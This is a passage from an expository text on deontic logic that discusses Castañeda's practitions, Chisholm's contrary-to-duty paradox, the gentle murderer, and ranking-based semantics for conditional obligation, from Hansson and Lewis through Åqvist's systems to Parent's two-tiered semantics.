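Castañeda's solution starts from grammar. In the first premise, the infinitive "to bandage" expresses what the duty prescribes, while "will murder" states a fact that helps identify the man Arthur must bandage. Castañeda calls an act considered as prescribed a "practition", in contrast to a proposition, and applies "ought" only to practitions. This restricts inheritance to cases where one practition implies another. "Arthur to bandage the man he will murder" implies the proposition that Arthur will murder a man, but not the practition "Arthur to murder a man", so the third step fails.

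The same act can play either role. Suppose a work agreement obliges a man to rewrite his footnotes if and only if he mislays them. Although "if and only if" normally works in both directions, it doesn't follow that he is obliged to mislay them if and only if he rewrites them, because the agreement prescribes only the rewriting.

Circumstances can usually be moved outside the scope of "ought". If p is a circumstance and A is a practition, then O(p & A) is equivalent to p & O A. The first premise therefore means that Arthur will murder Jones and that he ought to bandage him. An obvious objection is that the premise could be written that way from the start, without practitions.

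Castañeda replies with a rule for a committee: it ought to be that someone who chaired a meeting last year presides this year. The duty falls on last year's chairs as a group. No particular person ought to preside, so "someone" has to stay under the "ought", and so does "chaired a meeting last year", because it describes that same someone. In SDL it would follow that someone ought to have chaired a meeting last year, which is the Good Samaritan paradox again. One could avoid this by first picking out the group of people who chaired meetings and then saying that one of them ought to preside, but that requires more formal apparatus than simple quantifiers and is further from how people speak.

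Castañeda's distinction works well for the Samaritan and for Langton's father, whose illness is a circumstance. It doesn't help with Ross's letter, because mailing and burning are both things one could prescribe, so Castañeda has to rely there on his point about normal speech. The distinction solves only part of the problem of derived obligation. Castañeda can no longer infer "if you steal, you ought to set fire to the shop", where the stealing is a circumstance, from "you ought not to steal". But he treats this "if" as the material conditional, which is true whenever its first clause is false, so the sentence still holds for everyone who doesn't steal.

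### Giving inheritance up

In his new logic, von Wright drops the principle that an obligation to do A and B implies an obligation to do A. If someone orders you to enter a garden through a certain gate and you find it locked, the order clearly doesn't oblige you to jump the fence, even though that is a way of entering. Von Wright therefore denies that the order implies a duty to enter regardless of how you do it. A defender of the principle can agree that you have no duty to jump the fence. You can't obey the order without entering, so you ought to enter, but only as part of obeying it, and jumping the fence isn't part of that.

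Von Wright replaces inheritance with a weaker rule. If every act of an obligatory kind has some further feature, a rational code will not forbid acts with that feature. So if you ought to return a borrowed car by noon, returning it can't be forbidden, but it need not be obligatory in its own right.

Later logicians have found several ways to do without inheritance. Hilpinen and McNamara describe the work of Frank Jackson (1985) and Lou Goble (1990), for whom, roughly, p ought to be the case if things would go better if p were true than if it were not. Suppose you are so angry that if you either mailed or burned the letter, you would burn it. Mailing it would be better than not mailing it, so you ought to mail it. But if you did one or the other, you would burn it, which is worse than leaving it on your desk, so it is false that you ought to mail it or burn it.

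The Stanford article sets out a more general method, neighbourhood semantics. Each possible world has a list of the propositions that are obligatory there, where a proposition is a set of worlds. O p is true at a world if the set of worlds where p is true is on that world's list. The list can include the set of worlds where you mail the letter without including the larger set where you mail it or burn it, so an obligation to mail the letter doesn't have to imply an obligation to mail it or burn it. But the method also fails to guarantee that an obligation to return the car by noon implies an obligation to return the car. Most of us would want to keep that inference, and a logician who uses this method has to add a special condition to get it back.

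The proof above shows that anyone who wants to keep the step from "A and B" to "A" but give up the step from "A" to "A or B" must stop letting equivalent formulas replace each other. Kit Fine's truthmaker semantics, also described in the Stanford article, does this. Fine interprets a command by the acts that exactly comply with it and those that exactly contravene it. Only mailing the letter exactly complies with "mail it". But one could comply with "mail it, and mail it or burn it" by doing both, if that were possible, so the two commands have different meanings even though they are logically equivalent in SDL. This blocks the proof at its first step. Giving up replacement is a large change to make for Ross's letter alone, because that paradox already has a fairly good explanation.

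### Makinson and the worry beads

Once acts enter deontic logic, we have to say which acts a norm is about. Jaakko Hintikka had proposed that a rule about a kind of act is a claim about every individual act. On his analysis, the chess rule against castling in check means that, for every act x, it is forbidden that x be a case of castling in check. The analysis keeps O, P and F as operators on sentences, as in SDL, and adds quantifiers over acts.

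Makinson tests this with the example of a no-smoking sign in a hospital waiting room. You are sitting there fingering a string of worry beads. This is an individual act, so the sign should imply that it is forbidden for that act to be a case of smoking. That is a strange thing to say, because if you had been smoking, you would have performed a different act.

Hintikka's analysis runs into worse trouble in a hospital where smoking isn't forbidden. On his analysis, this means that there is at least one act that is not forbidden to be a case of smoking. That act might be your fingering of the beads, another visitor's chewing of gum, or someone's actual smoking across the room. If only the actual smoking qualifies, it is hard to see why the gum-chewing should be forbidden to be a case of smoking when smoking is allowed across the room. Makinson finds no way to decide which acts qualify, and concludes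 that such claims about individual acts have no clear meaning. The no-smoking sign forbids *anyone* to smoke at *any time*, so we should quantify over people and occasions instead.

In the same volume, von Wright treats "forbidden" as a property of acts, an alternative Makinson does not discuss. Von Wright can simply say that fingering beads is not an act of a forbidden kind. But to express a norm that applies to everybody, he too connects norms to people and occasions. He suggests a relation between an agent, an occasion and a norm, and quantifies over agents and occasions.

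Even when formulas specify people and occasions, Makinson thinks no single form fits every rule. "You must pay your membership fee" requires one payment within a set period. "You must not commit adultery" applies at all times. "You must drive on the right" applies whenever you are driving, but doesn't require you to drive all the time. Permissions often carry unstated conditions as well. In Makinson's example, a traveller who hears that women may drive in Oman will assume that they need a licence. The grammar of these sentences doesn't reveal the differences, so a logician has to know what a rule is for before writing it as a formula.

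## Why do duties that follow a violation cause trouble?

Some rules apply only after someone has broken another rule. If you return a library book late, you must pay a fine, and if you have hurt a friend, you should apologise. Logicians call these contrary-to-duty obligations. We need them because everyone neglects a duty now and then, and what they do next still matters. Rosetus's duty to repent and the duty to help a man who has been robbed are also examples.

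SDL handles such duties badly. Nobody returns the book late in an ideal world, so we can't use ideal worlds to work out what a late borrower owes.

### Chisholm's four sentences

In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed how serious the problem is with a very short story:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
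4. He does not go.

This situation is ordinary. The neighbours need help and would like some notice, and it would be cruel to leave them waiting for someone who never arrives. A logic in which this situation is contradictory is therefore flawed.

Loewer and Belzer (1983) point out in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* that the sentences also seem to be independent, meaning that none of them implies any other. We can check this by changing the story in four ways, each of which makes one sentence false and can leave the other three true. In the first, Jones never had a duty to help, but anyone who does come should say so and anyone who doesn't should not pretend otherwise. In the second, the neighbours are happy for helpers to turn up unannounced. In the third, they are in a panic that only a promise of help will calm, so Jones should tell them he is coming even if he isn't. In the fourth, Jones goes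 to help.

### Writing the story in SDL

Let h be "Jones helps his neighbours" and t be "Jones tells them he is coming". The duty to help is O h, and the fact that he stays at home is ¬h. The difficulty is where to put O in the two conditionals, since it can go in front of the whole conditional or only in front of the second half.

| Version | "If he goes, he ought to tell them" | "If he does not go, he ought not to tell them" | Result |
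|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | O(h → t) | ¬h → O¬t | contradiction |
| O outside | O(h → t) | O(¬h → ¬t) | O(¬h → ¬t) already follows from O h |
| O inside | h → O t | ¬h → O¬t | h → O t already follows from ¬h |

The mixed version is closest to Chisholm's wording. By axiom K, O(h → t) and O h give O t, so Jones ought to tell his neighbours that he is coming. By modus ponens, ¬h and ¬h → O¬t give O¬t, so he ought not to tell them. Axiom D rules out having both O t and O¬t, so this version of the story is inconsistent.

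Putting O outside both conditionals removes the contradiction but makes the contrary-to-duty sentence redundant. Since ¬h is false whenever h is true, h implies ¬h → ¬t. By inheritance, O h then implies O(¬h → ¬t). By the same argument, O h implies O(¬h → t), so we also get "if he does not go, he ought to tell them he is coming". This is the paradox of derived obligation again. Jones helps in every ideal world, so there is no ideal world in which he stays at home, and any claim about all such worlds is trivially true.

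If O is put inside both conditionals, the other conditional, h → O t, becomes redundant instead. Jones does not go, so h is false, and both h → O t and h → O¬t are true whatever his duties are. By staying at home, Jones would make it true that if he goes, he ought to tell his neighbours, and also that if he goes, he ought not to tell them.

This version has another defect, which Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot named the "pragmatic oddity" in 1996. It yields O h and O¬t, and in SDL two duties always combine into one, so we get O(h & ¬t), which means that Jones ought to help his neighbours without telling them he is coming. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* uses a version about promises, where the result is even stranger. You ought to keep your promise, and if you don't, you ought to apologise. If you break it, it follows that you ought to keep your promise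 *and* apologise for not keeping it.

One combination is left, h → O t with O(¬h → ¬t). Loewer and Belzer reject it too, since it makes both conditionals redundant.

Anyone who believes in moral dilemmas might prefer to keep the mixed version and drop axiom D, so that O t and O¬t no longer contradict each other. But Jones would still face a dilemma about whether to tell his neighbours, and Chisholm's story contains no dilemma. In SDL without D, a single conflict also makes everything obligatory, and the pragmatic oddity remains. McNamara and Prakken write in *Introduction* that they know of nobody who has proposed conflicting obligations as a solution to the paradox.

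### Factual and deontic detachment

Since neither position for O works, many logicians follow von Wright's 1956 suggestion and give conditional obligation its own two-place operator. O(q/p) means "given p, it is obligatory that q". An unconditional duty O p is then a duty given any logical truth. Chisholm's story becomes O h, O(t/h), O(¬t/¬h) and ¬h. In the usual systems, a conditional duty no longer follows merely because its condition is false or forbidden, so the redundancy disappears.

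We still need to know when a conditional duty gives rise to an unconditional one. There are two obvious rules:

- Factual detachment: from O(q/p) and p, infer O q.
- Deontic detachment: from O(q/p) and O p, infer O q.

Both look like everyday reasoning. You must pay a fine if your book is late, and it is late, so you must pay. You ought to visit your aunt, and if you visit her you ought to take back her spare key, so you ought to take back the key.

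But if both rules hold without restriction, Chisholm's story is inconsistent again. We can derive O t from O h and O(t/h) by deontic detachment, and O¬t from ¬h and O(¬t/¬h) by factual detachment. The mixed version was inconsistent for the same reason, since it combined a formula like O(h → t), which allows deontic but not factual detachment, with one like ¬h → O¬t, which allows factual but not deontic detachment.

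Peter Mott, Brian Chellas and Azizah al-Hibri built systems that keep factual detachment and give up deontic detachment. Logicians who take this approach usually treat a conditional duty as an ordinary "ought" within an ordinary "if" statement, though the "if" is stronger than the material conditional. The duty to tell the neighbours applies if Jones goes, and he isn't going, so all he ought to do now is avoid misleading them, which is useful advice for someone in his position.

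But al-Hibri's system would let people escape the duties that depend on a promise just by breaking the promise. Loewer and Belzer retell the story with Arabella, who ought to buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother and ought to call her if she buys it. Arabella doesn't buy the ticket, so in al-Hibri's system it is never true that she ought to call. Loewer and Belzer think she did have a duty to call and lost it only once she was determined not to go, so their own solution brings in time.

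The other camp, which includes Bengt Hansson and David Lewis, keeps deontic detachment but gives up factual detachment. It usually interprets conditional duties by ranking possible worlds. Jones ought to help, so he ought to tell his neighbours he is coming, and staying at home cancels neither duty. "If he does not go, he ought not to tell them" remains true, but Jones can't use it to work out what he ought to do, even though he is in the situation it was meant for. The Stanford article asks what the point of such a conditional is if we can never detach anything from it.

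Many in this camp reply that we may infer O q from O(q/p) only when p is settled, meaning that p is true on every course of events still open. You do have to pay the library fine, because the book is late and nothing can change that now. But this restricted rule gives Jones no guidance while he can still set out.

Unrestricted factual detachment is also doubtful for a reason unrelated to wrongdoing. McNamara and Prakken give the example of a salt shaker. One rule is that if you ask to use mine, I should let you, and another is that if you ask and I know it contains poison, I should not. If you ask and I do know, it follows by factual detachment that I should let you use it and also that I should not. A defender can reasonably reply that the first rule was never strictly true, because it left out an exception. But few everyday rules state all their exceptions, so few of them would be strictly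 true.

### The gentle murderer

In 1984 James Forrester published a case that looks much like Chisholm's but is harder to deal with. In McNamara and Prakken's version, Smith ought not to kill his mother, but if he does, he ought to kill her gently, and he does kill her.

Let k be "Smith kills his mother" and g be "Smith kills his mother gently". The premises are O¬k, k → Og and k.

1. From k and k → O g, we get O g: Smith ought to kill his mother gently.
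2. Killing someone gently is a way of killing them, so g implies k. By inheritance, O g implies O k: Smith ought to kill his mother.
3. O k and O¬k contradict each other by axiom D.

Dropping D would not help much, since the second step is already absurd.

Forrester's own derivation is slightly different. According to Joaquin (2023), in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*, it starts from O(k → g) and moves the O inside with the principle O(p → q) → (p → O q). This principle is not a theorem of SDL. Substituting p for q turns its antecedent into O(p → p), which is a theorem by necessitation, so adding the principle would yield p → O p and make everything that happens obligatory. The same reasoning gives ¬p → O¬p, so if p is false, O¬p is true, and by D, p is not obligatory. Together these give p ↔ O p, the same collapse that Menger found in Mally's system. The paradox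 doesn't need the principle, because it can start from k → O g instead.

In Chisholm's case, a defender of factual detachment can restore consistency by giving up deontic detachment, because the duty not to tell the neighbours conflicts only with a duty that we derived by deontic detachment. Forrester's argument doesn't use deontic detachment. The duty to kill gently comes from factual detachment, and it conflicts with the original duty not to kill because Smith can't kill his mother gently without killing her. Jones, by contrast, could have helped his neighbours without telling them.

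Other ways of defending factual detachment are also less convincing here. One can say that Jones's duty to help is only an *ideal* duty now that he has decided to stay at home, but it is much harder to believe that Smith's duty not to kill his mother is only ideal because he is going to kill her. As the Stanford article points out, unrestricted factual detachment would make a slightly less terrible act obligatory because someone is going to do something terrible that they could still avoid. We also cannot say that one duty lapses before the other begins, because the killing and the gentle killing happen at the same time.

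The problem is easier to handle for those who reject factual detachment. O¬k and O(g/k) are consistent, and we cannot infer O g from the fact that Smith kills his mother. "If he kills her, he ought to kill her gently" then means that a gentle killing would be less bad than a violent one, and it does not imply that he ought to kill anyone.

Forrester himself suspected that inheritance was at fault, although Joaquin notes that he did not develop the idea. Without inheritance, we can't get from O g to O k, but the duty to kill gently remains, and the contradiction can return in another way. If Smith ought not to kill his mother, then surely he ought not to kill her gently. This inference from O¬k to O¬g also uses inheritance, because not killing her implies not killing her gently. If we keep this seemingly harmless case, we have both O g and O¬g. To avoid the paradox by giving up inheritance,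 we would have to deny that a ban on killing is also a ban on gentle killing.

Castañeda, who called this "the deepest paradox of deontic logic" in a 1985 talk, inspired a different answer. It treats Smith's killing his mother as a circumstance, so that the duty prescribes only that the killing be gentle. The same approach worked for the Good Samaritan, but Forrester thought it failed here because "gently" is an adverb and not a separate clause. The answer also assumes that a particular killing could have been either gentle or violent. Makinson's concern about the worry beads seems relevant, since a gentle killing might have been a different act.

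Joaquin develops Castañeda's approach by applying O only to imperatives, and argues that the paradox is then badly formulated. It is a fact that Smith kills his mother if he kills her gently, but facts alone don't let us infer one duty from another. However, Joaquin accepts that "go and clean your room" implies "clean your room". By the same standard, "kill her gently" seems to imply "kill her", which would make the argument valid again. Joaquin reports that there was still no agreed solution in 2023.

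### Tests for a solution

Logicians still try out new systems on both cases. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025), for instance, rewrites Chisholm's story as one about a manager who ought to review a budget. It is easy to repair one case and spoil another, so it helps to have an explicit list of requirements. José Carmo and Andrew Jones drew up the best-known one in 2002. Libal and Pascucci (2018), in *Automated Reasoning in Normative Detachment Structures with Ideal Conditions*, list eight criteria, given here in terms of Chisholm's story:

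1. The formulas are consistent.
2. None of them follows from the others.
3. The method also works for examples that don't seem to involve time or action.
4. The two conditional sentences have the same kind of logical form.
5. We can derive what Jones actually ought to do, which is not to tell his neighbours he is coming.
6. We can derive what he ideally ought to do, which is to help them and tell them.
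7. We can express the fact that he has violated a duty.
8. We can't derive the pragmatic oddity.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes a ninth requirement, that the logical form we give one sentence should not depend on the forms we give the others. This matters in practice because someone translating a statute into logic must write each rule before knowing who will break which one.

The third test is included because some contrary-to-duty rules are about how things are arranged. A building code might say that an entrance must have no step, and that if it has one, the step must have a yellow edge. Both requirements apply at the same time, and neither mentions what anyone does. A solution that relies on one duty expiring before another begins will have trouble with such rules.

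The fifth and sixth tests are less neutral than the rest because they assume we should be able to derive both an actual and an ideal duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" doesn't seem to have two such meanings, and that the duties differ only in when they apply. Loewer and Belzer ask only that a solution explain why each kind of detachment seems plausible.

Others doubt that one logic can do everything on the list. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, quotes a review by Jaap Hage, who thought that reasoning about the ideal and about what to do in the real world are "hard to reconcile in one logic" unless separate parts of it handle them. Carmo and Jones built such a system, which passes all nine tests by the Internet Encyclopedia's count. But passing them does not guarantee sensible results elsewhere.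 Kjos-Hanssen proved that in the 2022 version of their system, plausible assumptions about exam grades imply that a student who misses an A ought to get a C, even if a B is still possible.

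## Can a ranking of worlds state duties after a violation?

SDL sorts worlds into two classes, ideal and non-ideal. If Jones stays at home, every world that fits the facts is non-ideal, and SDL cannot rank any of them above another. Yet it is plainly better to stay at home without promising to come than to stay at home after promising. Sven Danielsson in 1968, Bengt Hansson in 1969 and David Lewis in the early 1970s therefore replaced the two classes with a betterness ranking, which orders worlds by how good or how nearly ideal they are.

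Lewis (1974), in *Semantic Analyses for Dyadic Deontic Logic*, explains the idea with a robbery. Nobody ought to rob you, so it ought not to be that somebody robs you and somebody else then helps you. But given that you have been robbed, you ought to get help. The robbery rules out the best worlds, and "the best of a bad lot" that remains are some of the worlds where you get help.

A p-world is a world where p is true. O(q/p) is true when all the best p-worlds are q-worlds, and P(q/p) is true when at least one of them is. An unconditional duty O q is a duty given a logical truth, so it depends on the best worlds of all. According to the Stanford article, under a few natural conditions on the ranking, the theorems about unconditional duties are exactly those of SDL. The ranking adds an account of conditional duties.

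### Jones on four ranked worlds

We can rank the four combinations of helping (h) and telling (t) in Chisholm's story like this:

| World | h (helps) | t (tells) | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | true | true | best |
| w2 | true | false | middle |
| w3 | false | false | middle |
| w4 | false | true | worst |

It makes no difference to the four sentences how w2 and w3 compare with each other. We can now check them in turn:

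- O h, "Jones ought to help": the best world of all is w1, and he helps there.
- O(t/h), "if he helps, he ought to tell them": he helps in w1 and w2. The better of these is w1, where he tells them.
- O(¬t/¬h), "if he does not help, he ought not to tell them": he stays at home in w3 and w4. The better of these is w3, where he doesn't tell them.
- ¬h, "he does not help": this is true if the actual world is w3 or w4.

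All four sentences are true at w3, so they are consistent. They are also independent, because we can make any one false while the others stay true. If we move w3 to the top, Jones has no duty to help. If we swap w1 and w2, he ought to turn up unannounced, and if we swap w3 and w4, he ought to say he is coming even when he isn't. If we make w1 the actual world, he does go to help. The pragmatic oddity does not arise, since O(h & ¬t) is false because Jones both helps and tells in w1, the best world.

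Factual detachment fails in this model. At w3, Jones stays at home and O(¬t/¬h) is true, but O¬t is false because he tells his neighbours in the best world. Deontic detachment holds because, if the best worlds overall are h-worlds, they are also the best h-worlds, so whatever is obligatory given h is true in them.

Strengthening of the antecedent, which would let us add any condition to a duty by inferring O(q/p & r) from O(q/p), also fails. In the model, O t is true but O(t/¬h) is false. This treatment of Chisholm's story works only because strengthening and factual detachment both fail, as Xavier Parent points out in *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic*, a survey chapter in the second volume of the *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (Gabbay, Horty and colleagues, 2021).

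*Two-Phase Deontic Logic* (van der Torre and Tan 2000) uses the gentle murderer to show that strengthening can produce a duty to do the impossible. Smith ought not to kill. By inheritance he ought not to kill gently, and by strengthening he ought not to kill gently *given that he kills*. But given that he kills, he ought to kill gently, and he can't fulfil both duties. Allowing strengthening only where the duty can still be fulfilled doesn't prevent this, because Smith can kill without being gentle.

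We can't simply give up strengthening the condition of a duty, because a duty not to kill should imply a duty not to kill in the morning. Van der Torre and Tan instead fix the order of the steps. A derivation may strengthen a duty's condition and then weaken what the duty requires, but it may not strengthen the condition after weakening the requirement. This blocks the bad argument, which weakens "don't kill" to "don't kill gently" before adding the condition that you kill.

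### What counts as best

The definition leaves several things open, including the meaning of "best". A p-world can be best by being *optimal*, which means at least as good as every p-world, or by being *maximal*, which means that no p-world is better. Parent's survey shows that deontic logicians have often failed to distinguish the two.

Suppose you have promised to attend a wedding and a funeral that take place at the same hour. Perhaps neither choice is better and they are not equally good either, because they have no common scale. Then both are maximal, since nothing is better than either, but neither is optimal, since neither is at least as good as the other. If "best" means maximal, you ought to attend one or the other. If it means optimal, there are no best worlds, so "all the best worlds are q-worlds" is trivially true for every q, and you ought to do everything. The difference disappears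 if the ranking is total, which means that of any two worlds, at least one is at least as good as the other. Every maximal world is then also optimal.

Most logicians also assume that betterness is transitive, meaning that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Some moral philosophers and economists have questioned this. The standard illustration is Condorcet's voting paradox, in which three voters each have transitive preferences, but one majority prefers x to y, another prefers y to z, and another prefers z to x. In such a cycle, nothing is best in either sense. One repair is to count x as at least as good as y whenever a chain of comparisons leads from one to the other. The members of the cycle are then equally good, and all are best.

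The remaining choice is whether to assume that a best world always exists. Lewis was among those who objected to this "limit assumption", and it fails for some simple duties. Suppose you ought to return a friend's car by noon and, if you are late, the earlier you return it the better. For any time after noon there is an earlier time that is still after noon, so no late return is the best one. On the definition above, everything is then obligatory given that you are late, including setting fire to the car.

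Danielsson, Bas van Fraassen and Lewis gave a definition that avoids this. O(q/p) is true if there is some world where p and q are both true, and q is true in every p-world at least as good as that one. So if you are late returning a car due at noon, you ought to return it before one o'clock, since you do so in all the worlds where the delay is less serious, and you have no duty to set fire to it. The result is still slightly odd, because you also ought to return it before 12.10, before 12.01, and before every other time after noon, and no late return can satisfy all these duties.

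### How the choices fix the axioms

The Swedish logician Lennart Åqvist built three systems, E, F and G, as reconstructions of the three that Hansson had defined through rankings. Parent added a fourth between F and G. Each system contains the theorems of the one before it:

- **E** lets duties under the same condition combine, keeps inheritance for what a duty requires, and includes O(p/p).
- **F** adds that if p is possible, O(q/p) implies P(q/p). This rules out conflicting duties under any condition that could be true.
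- **F+(CM)** adds "cautious monotony": from O(q/p) and O(r/p), infer O(r/p & q). If borrowing a car obliges you to refuel it and to return it by noon, then refuelling it doesn't cancel the duty to return it.
- **G** adds "rational monotony": from P(q/p) and O(r/p), infer O(r/p & q). If you may also buy your friend a meal, then buying the meal doesn't cancel the duty to return the car.

Critics have often objected to O(p/p), because it implies that Smith ought to kill his mother, given that he kills her. In the semantics this is trivial, because the best worlds in which he kills her are worlds in which he kills her. Hansson, and later Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot, defended the principle. It is easier to accept if we take the condition as something that nobody can change any more. "Given that he kills her, he ought to kill her" sounds worse than SDL's duty to return the car or not return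 it, but is then just as empty.

The survey's main results connect the systems to the choices about the ranking. In the table, a ranking is "limited" if there is a best p-world whenever there is any p-world. It is "smooth" if every p-world is either a best p-world or worse than one.

| Conditions on the ranking | System if best = maximal | System if best = optimal |
|---|---|---|
| none | E | E |
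| total | E | E |
| limited | F | F |
| smooth | F+(CM) | F+(CM) |
| smooth and transitive | F+(CM) | G |
| smooth, transitive and total | G | G |

Each entry names a system whose axioms yield exactly the inferences that are valid in all rankings of that kind. The two columns differ only in the row for smooth, transitive rankings, and the example of the meal shows why. Let x be a best world among those in which you borrow the car and buy the meal. Since the meal is permitted, you also buy it in some best borrowing world, y. If "best" means optimal, x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as every borrowing world. By transitivity, x is at least as good as every borrowing world. So x is a best borrowing world, and in every such world the car is back by noon. If "best" only means maximal, we know only that y is not better than x. The two may be incomparable, and then transitivity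 doesn't show that x is a best borrowing world.

*An Analysis of Hansson's Dyadic Deontic Logic* (Spohn, 1975) gave an axiom system for Hansson's semantics and proved it complete and decidable. Spohn also argued that the assumption of totality makes no difference. Parent explains that this is right only because Spohn took the best worlds to be the optimal ones.

The results also limit what we can learn from the logic about whether betterness is transitive, which ethicists dispute. If "best" means maximal and worlds can be incomparable, the same inferences about duties remain valid without transitivity, so even a complete list of valid inferences would not settle the dispute.

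### From a fact to a duty

The main complaint about the ranking semantics is that factual detachment fails, so we can't infer what Jones ought to say from the mere fact that he stays at home. Defenders reply with a restricted rule that lets us infer O q from O(q/p) only when p is settled (□p).

The defenders don't need to add this rule to Åqvist's systems, because it already holds in all of them, even E, the weakest. In these systems, □p is true when p is true in every world of the model. If □p is true, the best p-worlds are the best worlds, so anything obligatory given p is obligatory without qualification.

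In the model for Jones, all four worlds are possible while he can still set out. The best is w1, so he ought to tell his neighbours that he is coming. Once it is too late to go, w1 and w2 are no longer possible. The best remaining world is w3, so he ought not to tell them. His duty changes when going becomes impossible, not when he decides to stay at home. The same timing seems right for Smith, who should not gain a duty to kill gently just by deciding to kill.

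This reply makes O¬h true and O h false, because Jones helps in neither of the two remaining worlds. We can derive what he ought to say from the restricted rule, but the rule also implies that he ought to stay at home, and we can no longer express his violation as O h & ¬h. To do that, we have to keep the ranking of all four worlds alongside the ranking of the two that remain.

### What "if" contributes

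Another objection is that the ranking semantics treats the operator O(q/p) as a single unit. This makes "if p, it ought to be that q" an idiom like "kick the bucket", whose meaning we cannot work out from its parts, even though English speakers understand "if" and "ought" separately in many other sentences. According to the Stanford article, many philosophical logicians, including Richmond Thomason and Daniel Bonevac, found the two-place operator untenable or at best provisional for this reason, and almost all linguists insist that "if" and "ought" have separate meanings.

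On the linguist Angelika Kratzer's account, the meaning of "ought" depends on two things from the context in which someone says it: a set of relevant facts, which limits the possible worlds to those that fit the facts, and an ordering of those worlds. "You ought to help" is true if you help in all the best worlds that fit the facts.

The word "if" only narrows down the worlds further. In "If you won't help, you ought not to say you will", the first clause removes the worlds in which you help. "Ought" then applies as before to the remaining worlds, and in the best of those you don't say you will help. "If" works the same way with other words that range over cases. In "If it rains, we usually eat indoors", it limits the occasions to rainy ones, and "usually" means that we eat indoors on most of them.

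Kratzer's account answers the complaint about meaning, since "if" and "ought" each keep one function and the conditional duty results from combining them. Its truth conditions are in effect those of Hansson and Lewis, and the Stanford article cites unpublished work by Lou Goble that finds no great difference in which inferences are valid. Factual detachment still fails unless the context already counts the fact among the relevant ones. If speakers take it for granted that you won't help, "you ought not to say you will" is true without any "if". But speakers can take your refusal for granted when it isn't settled and you are still able to help, so Kratzer's account yields more duties than the restricted rule.

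### The cottage and the fence

So far the ranking has dealt with one way of departing from a rule, which is to break it. We can also depart from a rule because it has an exception, and the two are easy to confuse. Prakken and Sergot imagine regulations for a holiday cottage:

1. There must be no fence.
2. If there is a fence, it must be white.

Both requirements apply at once, as with the building code's rules about steps, so an appeal to time doesn't help. Castañeda's distinction between circumstances and prescribed acts doesn't help either, because a fence and a white fence are both states of affairs. The case is easy to represent with a ranking in which having no fence is best, a white fence is worse, and a fence of another colour is worse still.

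Suppose a third rule allows a cottage by the sea to have a fence. It has the same grammatical form as the rule about white fences, since each attaches a condition to something that conflicts with the ban. But an inland owner with a white fence has broken the ban and then met the duty that applies to those who break it, while a seaside owner with a fence has not broken the ban. Treating the white-fence rule as an exception would let anyone avoid the ban by painting their fence white, and treating the seaside rule as a contrary-to-duty rule would put seaside owners in breach for doing what the regulations allow.

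Van der Torre and Tan define a contrary-to-duty obligation as a conditional duty whose condition is inconsistent with what another duty requires. The rule about white fences is one, because its condition, "there is a fence", is inconsistent with the required "there is no fence". The seaside rule is not, because a cottage can be by the sea without having a fence.

The ranking has no such test built in, which leads to a strange result. Let f be "there is a fence" and s be "the cottage is by the sea". The regulations give O¬f and P(f/s). If s were permitted, rational monotony would extend the ban on fences to cottages by the sea, which contradicts P(f/s). So s is not permitted, which means that in Åqvist's system G the cottage must not be by the sea. A system without rational monotony avoids this argument, but if the regulations *require* a fence by the sea, the same conclusion follows from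 the definition of "best" alone. No best world has a fence, and every best seaside world has one, so no best world is a seaside world.

### Two rankings instead of one

John Horty used rules of etiquette to raise a problem for the ranking semantics. You ought not to eat with your fingers, but if your host serves asparagus, you ought to eat with your fingers. The best-world definition then implies that your host ought not to serve asparagus, and Horty found it hard to believe that asparagus takes us into a less than ideal world. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, calls this the fallacy of the prohibited exception.

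The example also shows how much strengthening we want. If the ban on fingers were the only rule, a child would rightly assume that it covered asparagus too. Once we add the asparagus rule, the ban should no longer cover asparagus, but the duty about the napkin should still apply when asparagus is served. Adding a rule can therefore make a good conclusion bad. Logicians call such reasoning nonmonotonic, and the systems discussed so far don't allow for it, because in them extra premises never remove a conclusion.

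Parent's solution ranks worlds twice, by how *ideal* they are and by how *normal* they are. Both rankings come from explicit lists of rules. A world is more normal the fewer rules of the form "if p, then normally q" it falsifies, with more specific rules counting first. Suppose you normally don't eat asparagus, but in restaurants you normally do. The least normal world is then the one where you are in a restaurant but don't eat asparagus, because it falsifies the more specific rule.

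For the ideality ranking, one world is at least as good as another if every duty violated in it is also violated in the other. An exception must not count as a violation, so a duty doesn't count as violated in a world where a more specific duty overrides it. A duty overrides another if it meets three tests:

- The two duties cannot both be fulfilled.
- The condition of the overriding duty is more specific.
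- What the overridden duty requires is consistent with that more specific condition.

The third test, which Tan and van der Torre proposed in 1995, separates exceptions from violations. The asparagus rule passes because you can avoid eating with your fingers even when your host serves asparagus. The rule about white fences fails because a cottage with any fence already breaks the rule against fences. A white fence inland is therefore still a violation, and so is a gentle murder.

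If we leave the napkin on your lap throughout, there are four worlds to consider:

| Asparagus? | Fingers? | How normal? | Duty violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | normal | none |
| no | yes | normal | not to use your fingers |
| yes | yes | exceptional | none |
| yes | no | exceptional | to use your fingers for asparagus |

Eating asparagus with your fingers violates no duty, so it is exactly as good as eating something else with a fork, and no ban on asparagus follows. But if we ranked worlds by ideality alone, the general ban on eating with your fingers would disappear too, because some worlds where you do so would be as good as any where you don't. Parent calls this the "drowning" of a duty and reports that an earlier proposal, made by James Delgrande in 2020, has this problem. This matters when checking whether somebody has complied with a rule, since the rule has to hold before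 anyone can break it.

The normality ranking prevents this. In Parent's semantics, O(q/p) compares only the *most normal* worlds where p and q are true with the most normal worlds where p is true and q is false. It is true if, for at least one world in the first group, no world in the second group is as good. To evaluate "you ought not to eat with your fingers", we therefore look only at meals without asparagus, and the ban holds. To evaluate "if your host serves asparagus, you ought to eat with your fingers", we look at meals with asparagus, and this obligation also holds.

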